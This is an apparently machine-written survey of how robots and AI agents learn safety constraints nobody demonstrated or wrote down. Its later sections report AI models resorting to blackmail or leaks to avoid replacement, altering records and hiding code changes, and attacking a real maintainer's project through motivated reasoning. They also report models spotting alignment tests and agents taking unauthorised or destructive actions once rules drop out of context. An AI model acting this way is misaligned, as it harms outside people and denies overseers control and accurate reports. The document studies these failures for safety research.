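Someone has to carry out a demonstration, which for the isolation rule means waiting for an infectious patient or switching the light on for a drill. It is often cheaper and safer to show a person an imagined trip and ask what they think of it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first learns a simulator from earlier recordings, then searches for the imagined trajectory τ that maximises

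I(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here I(τ) measures how informative the person's answer is likely to be, p(τ) is how probable the trajectory is according to the simulator, and λ sets how much realism counts. The method uses four measures of informativeness in turn, which favour trajectories on which several copies of the learned reward model disagree, those the model rates very highly, those it rates very badly, and those unlike any the person has labelled. The highly rated ones can expose a dangerous shortcut that the model wrongly rewards. The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the model learns from the labels before the machine acts in the real world.

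In one test in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (Leike and Reddy, 2019), an agent moved around a square with a goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. In training it always started at the lower left, so it had no reason to go near the trap. In the final test it started at the upper right. Methods that asked only about real training runs did not learn of any unsafe states, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. The agent still did not always finish the task, and its plotted success rate is roughly 60 to 80%.

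ReQueST found the trap because the designers had made it possible for the method to propose states there. A state in this test was just a pair of coordinates, so the method could propose any point in the square. The designers also set λ to zero, which let it propose points that the agent could not have reached from its starting position in one step. When the method was limited to trips the agent could make, it did not learn the task, and Reddy and colleagues say they designed the test to have that result. In another of their tests, which used handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test environment only 0 to 4. The method chose good questions about the missing digits, but it did not have to invent those digits because the image generator had been trained on all ten.

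The questions also become harder to answer when ReQueST is allowed to generate less realistic situations. In a car-racing game, it worked best when restricted to feasible trips, because the unrealistic images were difficult to interpret. The "users" in all these tests were programs that knew the true rewards.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replaced them with real people. The agent had to collect apples on a platform without falling off. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the platform so that a network could learn to simulate it, and labelling simulated trips took another 10 hours. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner collected all three, but it fell off more than 900 times in training even in the best case. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls,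 all of them the contractors' own mistakes.

Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall, retrained the simulator and collected new labels. The agent was about as safe as before, so it had learned to avoid falls without any in its data. This worked because the contractors gave bad marks for getting close to the edge, and the recordings contained plenty of near misses. They point out that some dangers have no near misses, such as a robot hand holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The isolation light is similar because it is either on or off, so recordings of the unlit corridor contain nothing that a person would mark as slightly unsafe.

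A learned simulator can also get the scene wrong. In a variant with dangerous red blocks, the simulator generated blocks in arbitrary places if the first image did not show the real ones, so the researchers started the agent facing the middle of the arena. The images were only 96 by 72 pixels, and the researchers told contractors to give a neutral score whenever a video was too blurred to follow. A warning light above a distant door might cover two or three pixels, and if the simulator blurred it, the contractors could easily mark the trip as harmless.

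### Labels on the machine's own attempts

A machine can also practise in an ordinary simulator while a person reviews what it does. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, save the reviewer's time by showing only trips that contain enough new states. The reviewer marks each segment as safe or unsafe, a classifier learns from the marks, and the machine continues practising under the learned constraint. This method suits rules that the demonstrations never made it tempting to break, because a machine seeking reward will try the tempting shortcut itself and the reviewer will see it. But the machine breaks the rule during training, so it has to practise in a simulator.

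In a comparison of ways to choose which trips to label, the method used about 1,950 labels on average and beat both random choice and choice by uncertainty, which each had a budget of 2,000. In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, it came within about 80% of the performance of the best run by a standard algorithm that was given the true constraint. In one task, a simulated swimmer had to stay out of part of its environment. It broke this rule in 0.01% of steps when trained with this method, but in 13% and 93% when trained with two other methods that learned from feedback, even though those two received a label for every trip. A script supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that people would give noisier ones.

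The result depends on what the method counts as new. The method converts each state into a short code of plus and minus signs. Each sign records which side of a randomly chosen plane the state lies on, so similar states usually share a code. Suppose the delivery robot's state consists of 50 sensor readings of about 1 each, plus one for the light, which is 0 when off and 1 when on. Viewed as an arrow in space, this list of numbers rotates by only about 8 degrees when the light is switched on. A given spot in the corridor then has a 48% chance of getting the same 16-sign code whether the light is on or off. A 64-sign code cuts the chance to 5%, but many more harmless trips then count as new, and the reviewer has to look at them.

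If the robot steers by lidar, it can't detect the light, so the lit corridor can never count as new. The reviewer might notice the light on a video and mark the trip as unsafe. But the classifier resolves conflicting labels by majority, like the careless learner Matheson describes, so a larger number of safe trips with the light off would outweigh that mark.

Later work uses labels that are easier to provide. *TRACES* (Low and Kumar, 2025) uses a single safe-or-unsafe label for a whole trip, and its method works without being given the number of constraints or how much violation each allows. It learns a score for each step, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the trip is safe. A script again supplied the labels. Low and Kumar required about 90% of trips to be safe, because requiring all of them to be safe made the machine highly conservative, but a hard constraint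 such as the isolation rule allows no unsafe trips.

### Questions about what the machine may change

A machine can also ask about a rule without showing anyone a trip. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The machine may change only the features that the user has explicitly permitted it to. This protects every other feature on the list from the start, but it may rule out all the good plans, so the machine asks about the features that matter most.

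The method chooses questions by *minimax regret*, which means it picks the question whose worst possible loss is smallest. Suppose the delivery robot has three routes. One is worth 2 points and changes nothing, one is worth 10 but requires propping open a fire door, and one is worth 7 but requires moving a parked trolley. The robot can ask about only one of these changes.

- If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door must stay shut but moving the trolley would have been fine. The robot then earns 2 points when it could have earned 7, a regret of 5.
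- If it asks about the trolley, the worst case is that the trolley must stay put but propping open the door would have been fine. The robot then earns 2 when it could have earned 10, a regret of 8.

The robot therefore asks about the door, because it picks the rule that would get in its way most, whether or not anyone ever demonstrated that rule. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, extended the idea so that the robot keeps asking questions until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. Their method asked fewer questions than simple heuristics and needed less computation than brute-force search.

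The isolation rule is a difficult case because driving through a corridor seems to change only the robot's position. The robot would have a reason to ask only if its list included a feature such as "infection on the ward" and its model linked that feature to the lit corridor. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) considers machines that do not know about their side effects, such as a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it. It proposes learning from user feedback or changing the surroundings. A hospital could, for example, fit the corridor door with a lock that closes whenever the light comes on. The robot would then not have to learn the rule, but someone would have to think of adding the lock.

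### Clues in the state of a room

People also leave evidence of their rules in their surroundings. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been walking around it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turns this kind of inference into a calculation. For each possible set of preferences, a robot adds up the probabilities of all the past behaviour that could have led to the room's current state, then favours the preferences that make that state most likely. In small simulated worlds, the robot learned to avoid breaking the vase or stepping on a toy train, to collect apples and to keep the train supplied with batteries, though its instructions left these things out.

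It failed in a room where the vase was far from every sensible route that Alice, the human, could have taken. The vase would probably have been intact there whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned almost nothing from seeing it intact, and broke it. The same problem arises with a porter who heads for the kitchens while the light is on.

The robot did spare this vase when Shah and colleagues stopped telling it where Alice had started and had it treat every starting point as equally likely. The shortest route from some of those points ran through the vase, so the intact vase counted as evidence that she had avoided it. The robot reached the right conclusion, but it relied on trips that Alice never had a reason to make. By the same reasoning, it could decide to protect a dead leaf that happened to lie uncrushed on the floor, if its list of features included crushed leaves.

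In these tests, the designers wrote the features by hand, including the number of broken vases, and gave the robot an exact model of its world. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned models and reproduced a specific skill in a physics simulator from a single observed state. Unlike that skill, the isolation rule concerns what to avoid, and following it leaves few traces, because an empty corridor looks the same whether people are keeping out of it or are busy elsewhere.

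### With and without a light in the simulator

Suppose the hospital's engineers build a simulator by hand and include the light as a variable that is 0 when off and 1 when on. Training a neural network doesn't change the weights on an input that is always 0, as the light is in the recordings, so each copy of the reward model keeps the random values it started with for those weights. The copies therefore tend to disagree about trips with the light on, and a method that looks for disagreement has a good chance of proposing one. If it does, the porter marks the trip through the lit corridor as unsafe, and the robot has evidence about the rule before its first delivery.

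Now suppose the engineers leave out the light. The method may still generate a question about the corridor, but the imagined trip shows an ordinary corridor, and the porter correctly marks it as good. More such questions make the robot more confident that it is always allowed to use the corridor.

A simulator learned from the recordings would probably behave like the one without a light, even if its images showed the lamp above the door. The lamp was dark in every image, so the simulator would have no example of it lit. To fix this, someone would have to switch the lamp on while the cameras were running.

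The other methods depend on the light in a similar way:

| Method | What has to include the light | How the robot then learns the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations of many tasks | The list of errands and the recorded state | The porter takes a detour |
| Demonstrations chosen by uncertainty | The coordinates that define the constraint | The porter takes a detour on a requested trip |
| Questions about imagined trips | The simulator | The porter marks a trip as unsafe |
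| Labels on the machine's own attempts | The practice simulator and the robot's state | A reviewer marks an attempt as unsafe |
| Questions about side effects | The list of features and the model of what changes them | The user refuses permission |
| Clues in the state of a room | The list of features, and some trace left by the rule | The trace is hard to explain without the rule |

All of these methods can therefore bring out some rules whose trigger never arose in training, and some whose trigger arose when nobody was tempted to break them. They cannot bring out a rule if the machine has no way to represent its trigger.

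This is still useful, because the engineers do not have to know the rule. They can put every lamp, sign and barrier into the simulator without knowing what any of them means, then learn which ones matter from porters' answers. But the number of situations grows quickly. With 20 features that can each be on or off, every trip has more than a million versions, so the method has to select the few worth asking a porter about.

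The format of the question also matters. A porter who can only mark a trip as good, neutral or unsafe cannot mention a light that the trip does not show. With a space for comments, the porter could write "not when the light is on", even if the simulator had no light.

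## Can people write the constraints down, or do language models already know them?

The hospital could tell the robot about the isolation light in one sentence. Suppose the robot initially assigns a 1% probability to there being a rule that closes the corridor when the light is on, and a notice stating the rule is a thousand times more likely to be posted if the rule exists than if it doesn't. Reading the notice raises that probability to about 91%, while a thousand recorded trips with the light off would have left it at 1%. But someone has to think of writing the notice, and the robot has to act on it months later, in the middle of a delivery.

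### Why people leave rules out

Some knowledge is *tacit*, which means people act on it but can't put it into words. An experienced porter may slow down outside a room because the staff are moving differently, but could not write that down as a rule. Other rules seem too obvious to mention, like not breaking the plates in Kim and colleagues' kitchen. People remember many more only when the situation arises. A porter who lists the rules of the job in June may leave out the light because it has not been on since March.

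These could all be failures of recall, in which case the porter knows the complete list and a patient interviewer could extract it. Or there may be no complete list. On this view, people hold many partial models of the world, each of which gives them clear preferences about familiar situations, and what they say they want is a simplification of whichever model they are using at the time. Asked whether the list of rules is complete, the porter sincerely says yes. A machine that assumes the porter knows every rule will accept that answer, while one that assumes partial models will go on to ask about situations where they might conflict, such as a lit corridor with a patient on the far side who needs blood within three minutes.

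The porter may have no answer to that. The porter has never seen the rule about the light conflict with the rule about emergencies, and so has to decide on the spot what should happen. The basic isolation rule existed before anyone asked about it, but the emergency exception may not have, and in that case nobody could have written it down beforehand.

The usual reply is that a general principle can cover cases nobody listed. "Do not carry infection from one patient to another" covers both the lit corridor and a trolley that has rolled through a spill. This saves writing, but the robot then has to recognise when the principle applies. If it does not know that the light signals an infection, the principle gives it no reason to stop. The principle also does not settle what to do in the emergency, where it conflicts with a second principle about saving lives.

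### From a sentence to a trained model

The kind of robot described so far needs its constraints as numbers, so somebody has to translate rules written in words. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes a mapping that takes a rule such as "Do not reveal private data" and returns a violation cost for each action in each situation.

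Their own framework learns the costs from two sets of written demonstrations, one of good behaviour and one of bad. In a text-based game, a good demonstration might pick up a key, and a bad one might drink a poison potion and die. The bad demonstrations supply labelled violations, which the porter's recordings lacked. Anyone can write a story about a robot in a lit corridor without putting a patient at risk, but the writer has to know the rule already. Chua and colleagues report fewer violations in a small navigation test where the danger zones moved, which they present as a proof of concept.

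Developers of large language models usually leave the rules in prose. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes OpenAI's *deliberative alignment* method. Developers collect harmless and harmful prompts, label each with a safety category, and write a policy for every category. They then train a model on worked examples that include both the reasoning and the response, so it learns to identify the relevant policy and reason about it before answering. Because the developers fix the categories in advance, how the model handles a request that fits none of them depends on whether it extends this habit of reasoning to new cases.

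Anthropic has moved further away from lists. According to Fortune (2026), its 2023 constitution for Claude was a list of principles from sources such as the UN Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. During training, Claude used these principles to criticise and revise its own responses. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) generally favours good values and judgment over strict rules. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation so well that "it could construct any rules we might come up with itself". If that worked, nobody would have to think of the isolation rule beforehand, because Claude could derive the rule from the reasons behind it. Anthropic keeps a few hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack, and tries to explain the reasoning behind those too.

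### How far does the training carry?

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) reproduced the problem of ambiguous demonstrations on a small scale. They trained two copies of a small language model on the same conversations, in which an assistant states preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Either a taste for affordable things or a taste for American ones would explain these preferences. They had first trained each copy on a large set of synthetic documents about its *specification*, a text that describes how a model should behave. One specification explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by American values.

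Afterwards, the copy with the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The copy with the American documents took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The demonstrations were identical, so the documents must have caused the difference. A written rule about the isolation light would have to steer training in the same way, toward one of several explanations that fit the porter's trips equally well.

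Li and colleagues then tried the method on a safety problem. An agent handling a company's email discovers that the company may replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The demonstrations were single exchanges of conversation in which the agent had no tools and did not discover that it might be replaced. Reading the documents before training on the demonstrations cut the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training only on demonstrations with written-out reasoning, as in the first stage of deliberative alignment, cut the rates to 48% and 14%. With far more demonstrations, this simpler training did as well on the second model, so part of the documents' benefit was reducing the number of demonstrations needed.

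In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found that training on correct behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down temptations very similar to those in the test, the rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the values behind the refusal. They matched their best results from such transcripts with 1/28 as much text from quite different conversations, in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

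Giving reasons for rules also seems to make models less likely to misinterpret them. Li and colleagues wrote three specifications based on the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and the third broke each rule into many narrower ones. Two models trained on the rules alone reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act at rates of 20% and 6%. Adding reasons reduced these rates to 2% and 0%, while adding narrower rules reduced them to 12% and 2%.

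All of these tests used situations that differed from the demonstrations, but the subject was less new. The specification in Li and colleagues' email test gave guidance about self-preservation, the subject of the test. The result is good evidence that a model can apply a written rule in situations nobody demonstrated, but weaker evidence about whether it will follow a rule nobody wrote.

Training towards a known test can also hide the remaining gaps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios that resembled the test. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations very different from its training. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog have since tested agents in new simulated settings and found them altering records and hiding code changes, even though results on the original blackmail tests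 had improved substantially.

### What a model already knows from reading

Before any of this training, a language model learns to predict a vast amount of human writing, a stage called *pretraining*. This exposes it to rules that behaviour never reveals, because people often write about such rules, especially after someone has broken one. Infection-control manuals, accident reports and angry posts about deleted files describe situations that a set of demonstrations may never contain. A robot that used a language model could therefore start with a probability much higher than 1% that a warning light over a hospital door means "keep out".

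In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that can serve as a test of whether language models already know the constraints, although they designed it for another purpose. They gave five models legitimate office tasks in a simulated environment. Partway through, they replaced the agent's history with a summary that kept the task but left out the limits on what the agent could do. The agent could still finish by a permitted route, but a forbidden one was also open. Without the stated limits, any restraint had to come from the agent's general knowledge or from the way the task happened to unfold.

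Across 250 runs in ten kinds of work, the agents stayed within the missing limits 38% of the time. The rate depended heavily on the limit:

| What the agent had no authority to do | Runs in which it refrained |
|---|---|
| Grant someone a privileged role | 80% |
| Permanently purge records | 72% |
| Transfer money for a refund | 52% |
| Place a binding order with a supplier | 20% |
| Change live software to undo a faulty release | 0% |

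One plausible explanation is that people everywhere warn against handing out privileged access or destroying records without permission, whereas undoing a faulty release is often what an engineer should do. In this task the agent had to wait for a particular person's approval, which it could not have learned by reading about other companies. The hospital robot would have the same difficulty if the lamp above the door had an unusual meaning in that building. The models also varied widely, from 70% restraint for the best to 8% for the worst, so claims about what "language models" know shouldn't assume that they all apply the same norms.

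Results were similar in Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's scenarios, where the best model met every unstated requirement about half the time. Pretraining teaches models many constraints, but not reliably enough to replace a written list where a mistake would be serious.

Pretraining can also supply bad norms. Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on its pretraining wherever safety training leaves a gap. Pretraining text about AIs facing shutdown includes a lot of science fiction in which the AI fights back. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. They then trained a model on new stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of harmful behaviour fell even though the stories were not aimed at the test scenarios. In a larger version that combined such stories with documents about the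 constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

### Knowing a rule and obeying it

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise a constitution without internalising it. An incident in July 2026 let researchers examine this difference in unusual detail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed. The model had referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four other incidents, in which Claude models entered real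 systems during tests.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation to test whether the model was mistaken about the facts and would have stopped if it had known better. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 statements suggesting, or stating outright, that the maintainer was a real human outside the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

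With about four added statements, the model answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 statements, it still attacked in every run.

The researchers then added a section to the summary that told the model not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs, whereas before it had attacked in every run. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere between about 3% and 31%, which is far too high for a hard constraint. The explicit prohibition still did much more than 16 facts from which the model drew the same conclusion when asked. This weakens the hope that a model will derive unwritten rules from its understanding of a situation, because here it had that understanding and did not use it.

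Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The finding depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

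The models' written reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems, so the reasoning in many runs left out a question that the model could have answered correctly. In other runs, the reasoning mentioned possible harm but dismissed it. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who used such an assistant would have had the same file, so it was no evidence either way.

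When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 gave more of these invalid arguments than any other model tested. Every argument the researchers judged clearly invalid supported the convenient conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect it comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect.

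They also ran eight models through 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave in the runs where it did not go through with an attack.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason given for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
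| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult. Its score is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if the obstacles were removed.

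The low scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Those models often suspected an alignment test, while Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet, but the attacks it attempted were outside its instructions either way.

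### When a stated rule matters many steps later

Mythos 5 had the prohibition in its latest summary, but in ordinary use a person may state a rule once, early on, and expect it to hold for weeks. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures what happens to such rules. In its main example, a user asks an agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. The agent complies at first. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume but doesn't repeat the rule, and the agent starts deleting emails without approval.

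They built 103 scenarios of this kind and ran each in four versions, with either a short or a long history, and with or without the user repeating the rule when resuming the task. They count a failure as a GHOST event only if the agent, with a long history, finished the task safely when the user repeated the rule but unsafely when the user did not. This excludes agents that could not do the task and agents that would have ignored the rule even when the user repeated it.

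GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs when the history was long and the user did not repeat the rule. The rate was 1.0% when the user repeated the rule after a long history, and also 1.0% when the history was short, with or without repetition. The strict GHOST rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% across the seven models. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the agent could still read the rule.

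Even a small risk of this kind accumulates. If an agent has at least a probability ε of breaking the rule at each opportunity, however well it has behaved so far, then over n opportunities

P(at least one violation) ≥ 1 − (1 − ε)^n

With ε at 1%, the chance of at least one violation is 63% or more after 100 opportunities and 95% or more after 300. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that, even when the minimum risk changes from one opportunity to the next, a violation is certain to happen eventually if the minimum risks add up to infinity. A risk that shrinks fast enough may never lead to a violation. If the risks were 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, they would add up to 1/2, and the agent would have at least an even chance of never breaking the rule.

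In longer tasks, the summary that replaces the history may also omit the rule. Ying and colleagues' main experiment varied whether the summary omitted the rule and, separately, whether the software made a forbidden action possible. Each cell of the table covers 300 runs and shows how often the agent took an unauthorised action that had a real effect in the simulation.

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
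|---|---|---|
| Limits still in the agent's context | 0% | 9.3% |
| Summary omits the limits | 0% | 55% |

In the ten further kinds of work described earlier, the violation rate was 62% with the limits omitted and 0% with them restored. In four of those ten, the researchers also tried a summary that kept the limits. The violation rate was 0% with that summary, compared with 87% when the summary left the limits out, so shortening the history caused no violations as long as the limits were kept. Urgency mattered much less. In the cell with the 55% rate, time pressure or similar strain raised the rate from 49% to 61%.

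The researchers removed the limits on purpose, so these figures show what happens after a summary loses a rule, not how often real summaries lose one. Still, Ying and colleagues give a good reason to expect such losses. A summary naturally records what the agent has done and what remains, and it can be coherent without mentioning what the agent must not do. A rule that has not yet affected the work looks unnecessary. The 9.3% also shows that agents sometimes break a rule even when it is still in view.

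Shen and colleagues propose storing the rules outside the conversation. A language model breaks each stated rule into its scope, its trigger and what it requires. For the hospital, the scope would be deliveries, the trigger would be a lit lamp, and the requirement would be a detour. When a later task matches a rule, the system puts that rule back into the instructions, and a separate checker with fixed rules examines each action before it takes effect.

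With this system, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Zero failures in 515 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.6%, or higher if repeated runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. On a much smaller model, the system cut the GHOST rate from 27.8% to 1.9%, while a simple reminder in the prompt reduced it only to 23.3%. The store contains only what users have said, so if nobody ever told the agent to ask before deleting emails, there is no such rule for the system to restore or the checker to enforce.

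## Can a machine stay safe by being cautious about what training did not cover?

A robot can obey the isolation rule without having learned it, by detecting that the lamp is dark in all its recordings, treating a lit lamp as a possible danger, and taking the detour or calling the porter. In simulations, robots built this way avoid hazards that nobody told them about, and researchers have proved that an idealised machine would almost never be the first to cause a new kind of accident. But such a robot also avoids harmless new things, because its recordings don't show which new things are dangerous.

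### A reward function as evidence

Alice's robot drove into the lava because it took her reward function literally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose *inverse reward design*, in which the robot instead treats the function as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

The robot describes a route by its *features*, such as the number of dirt, grass and lava cells it crosses. The reward for the route is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by a weight. Alice writes down weights v, but the weights that express what she really wants are w, which the robot never sees. The robot assumes that she probably chose a v that gave good results, judged by w, on her training map:

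P(v | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ(v))

Here φ(v) is the average feature count of the routes the robot takes on the training map when it follows v, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule turns this around to give the robot's belief about w:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) ÷ Z(w)

P(w) is the *prior*, the robot's belief before it saw Alice's weights. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every set of weights she could have written.

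Suppose the robot's route on the training map crosses eight dirt cells and two grass cells. Then w·φ(v) is 8 times the dirt weight, plus 2 times the grass weight, plus 0 times the lava weight. The map has no lava, so the lava weight is also multiplied by zero in every term of Z(w) and drops out of the formula. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about the lava weight therefore does not change. Even if Alice wrote a lava weight of zero, the robot gives a true weight of −100 the same probability as it did before she wrote anything.

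Z(w) is hard to calculate, because the robot would have to plan a route for every reward function Alice could have written. One of the paper's approximations has the robot infer the reward as if it had watched β demonstrations of the behaviour her weights produce. The same reasoning therefore applies to the porter's recordings, which leave the weight on a lit corridor just as undetermined.

### Planning for the worst case

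To stay out of the lava, the robot has to be both uncertain and *risk-averse*, meaning that it gives extra importance to bad possibilities. If it plans for the highest average reward, only lava's average weight matters, and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out in a comment on Cohen and Hutter that this average stays at zero.

For example, on the delivery from the laboratory to the wards, the corridor route has a penalty of 5 and the detour has a penalty of 12. The robot draws five possible weights for "entering the corridor while the light is on" from its belief: −20, −6, 0, 8 and 18, which average zero.

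| Sampled weight | −20 | −6 | 0 | 8 | 18 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the corridor | −25 | −11 | −5 | 3 | 13 | −5 | −25 |
| Reward for the detour | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 | −12 |

A robot that maximises the average drives through the corridor, while one that maximises the worst case takes the detour. But the cautious robot still treats the rule as a penalty, so it would enter the lit corridor if a broken lift raised the penalty for the detour above 25. It would also enter if its prior ruled out any weight below −7, so the designers have to allow for very bad outcomes in the prior.

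Another form of risk aversion subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average value. The 2026 paper *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies this to a small grid in which the demonstration leaves the reward of one tile unknown. The average value is 8.0 for cutting through the tile and 5.2 for going round it. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the value of cutting through to 2.7, so the cautious agent goes round.

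Worst-case planning also depends on how the engineers code the features. Suppose they record the lamp as 1 when it is off and 0 when it is on. The reading is then always 1 in training, which leaves its weight undetermined. The robot multiplies this unknown weight by 1 in the unlit corridor and by 0 in the lit one, so the familiar unlit corridor looks risky and the lit one looks safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring features relative to a reference point, such as their average in training. An unlit lamp then counts as 0 and a lit one as −1, so the unknown weight affects only the lit corridor.

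The researchers also compared taking the worst case once for a whole route with taking it separately at each step. The step-by-step version is more cautious, since a different sample can be the worst at each step, and it was considerably more reliable. They suspect this is because a small set of samples may not include one that is bad for every unfamiliar terrain at once.

### Experiments with lava and mud

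Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot touched lava.

In the two easier versions, the robot read the terrain directly. The first version included a reading for lava, which was always zero in training. The second had two sets of sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test one set registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. In either version, a robot that took the written reward literally could drive onto the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava, and in the second version it went to a target that both sets of sensors agreed on.

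In the two harder versions, the robot had no feature for lava. It received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. The designer's intended reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. When the designer fitted a reward directly to the 50 numbers, the cautious robot did nearly as well as in the easier versions. Lava produced unusual combinations of numbers, and many reward functions that matched on grass and dirt differed on those combinations.

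All the methods did much worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava, so it sometimes labelled a lava cell as the target, and the planner received only the label. A hospital robot would have the same problem if its vision system reduced every corridor to "clear" or "blocked".

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, applied the idea to demonstrations instead of written rewards. A person steered a simulated ground robot through a part of a village that had no mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt and avoiding grass. An ordinary learning method gave grass a weight of −0.304 and left mud at its starting value of 0, so it ranked mud above grass only because the demonstration had included no mud. The researchers then ran each method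 five times on three routes with mud nearby.

| | Time in mud, ordinary method | Time in mud, cautious method | Path length, ordinary method | Path length, cautious method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1 | 31% | 21% | 327 | 336 |
| Route 2 | 17% | 0% | 267 | 436 |
| Route 3 | 90% | 0% | 465 | 455 |

Avoiding mud barely lengthened two of the routes but made route 2 longer by 63%. A version that started with some information about which terrains are preferable cut the time in mud on route 1 to 6%.

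Caution explains less of these results than the method's name suggests. The method is supposed to give a feature the lowest possible weight when uncertainty about that feature, on a scale from 0 to 1, reaches a threshold. The threshold was 0.99 and the uncertainty about mud was 0.981, so the robot used the average weight instead, which was −0.687. The average was negative largely because the designers had allowed only the weights −2, −1, 0 and 1, which in effect built in the assumption that unknown terrain is probably somewhat bad. At a threshold of 0.95, the robot would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2, and would no longer have distinguished terrain it had never seen from terrain the driver had merely avoided.

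### When the new thing is harmless

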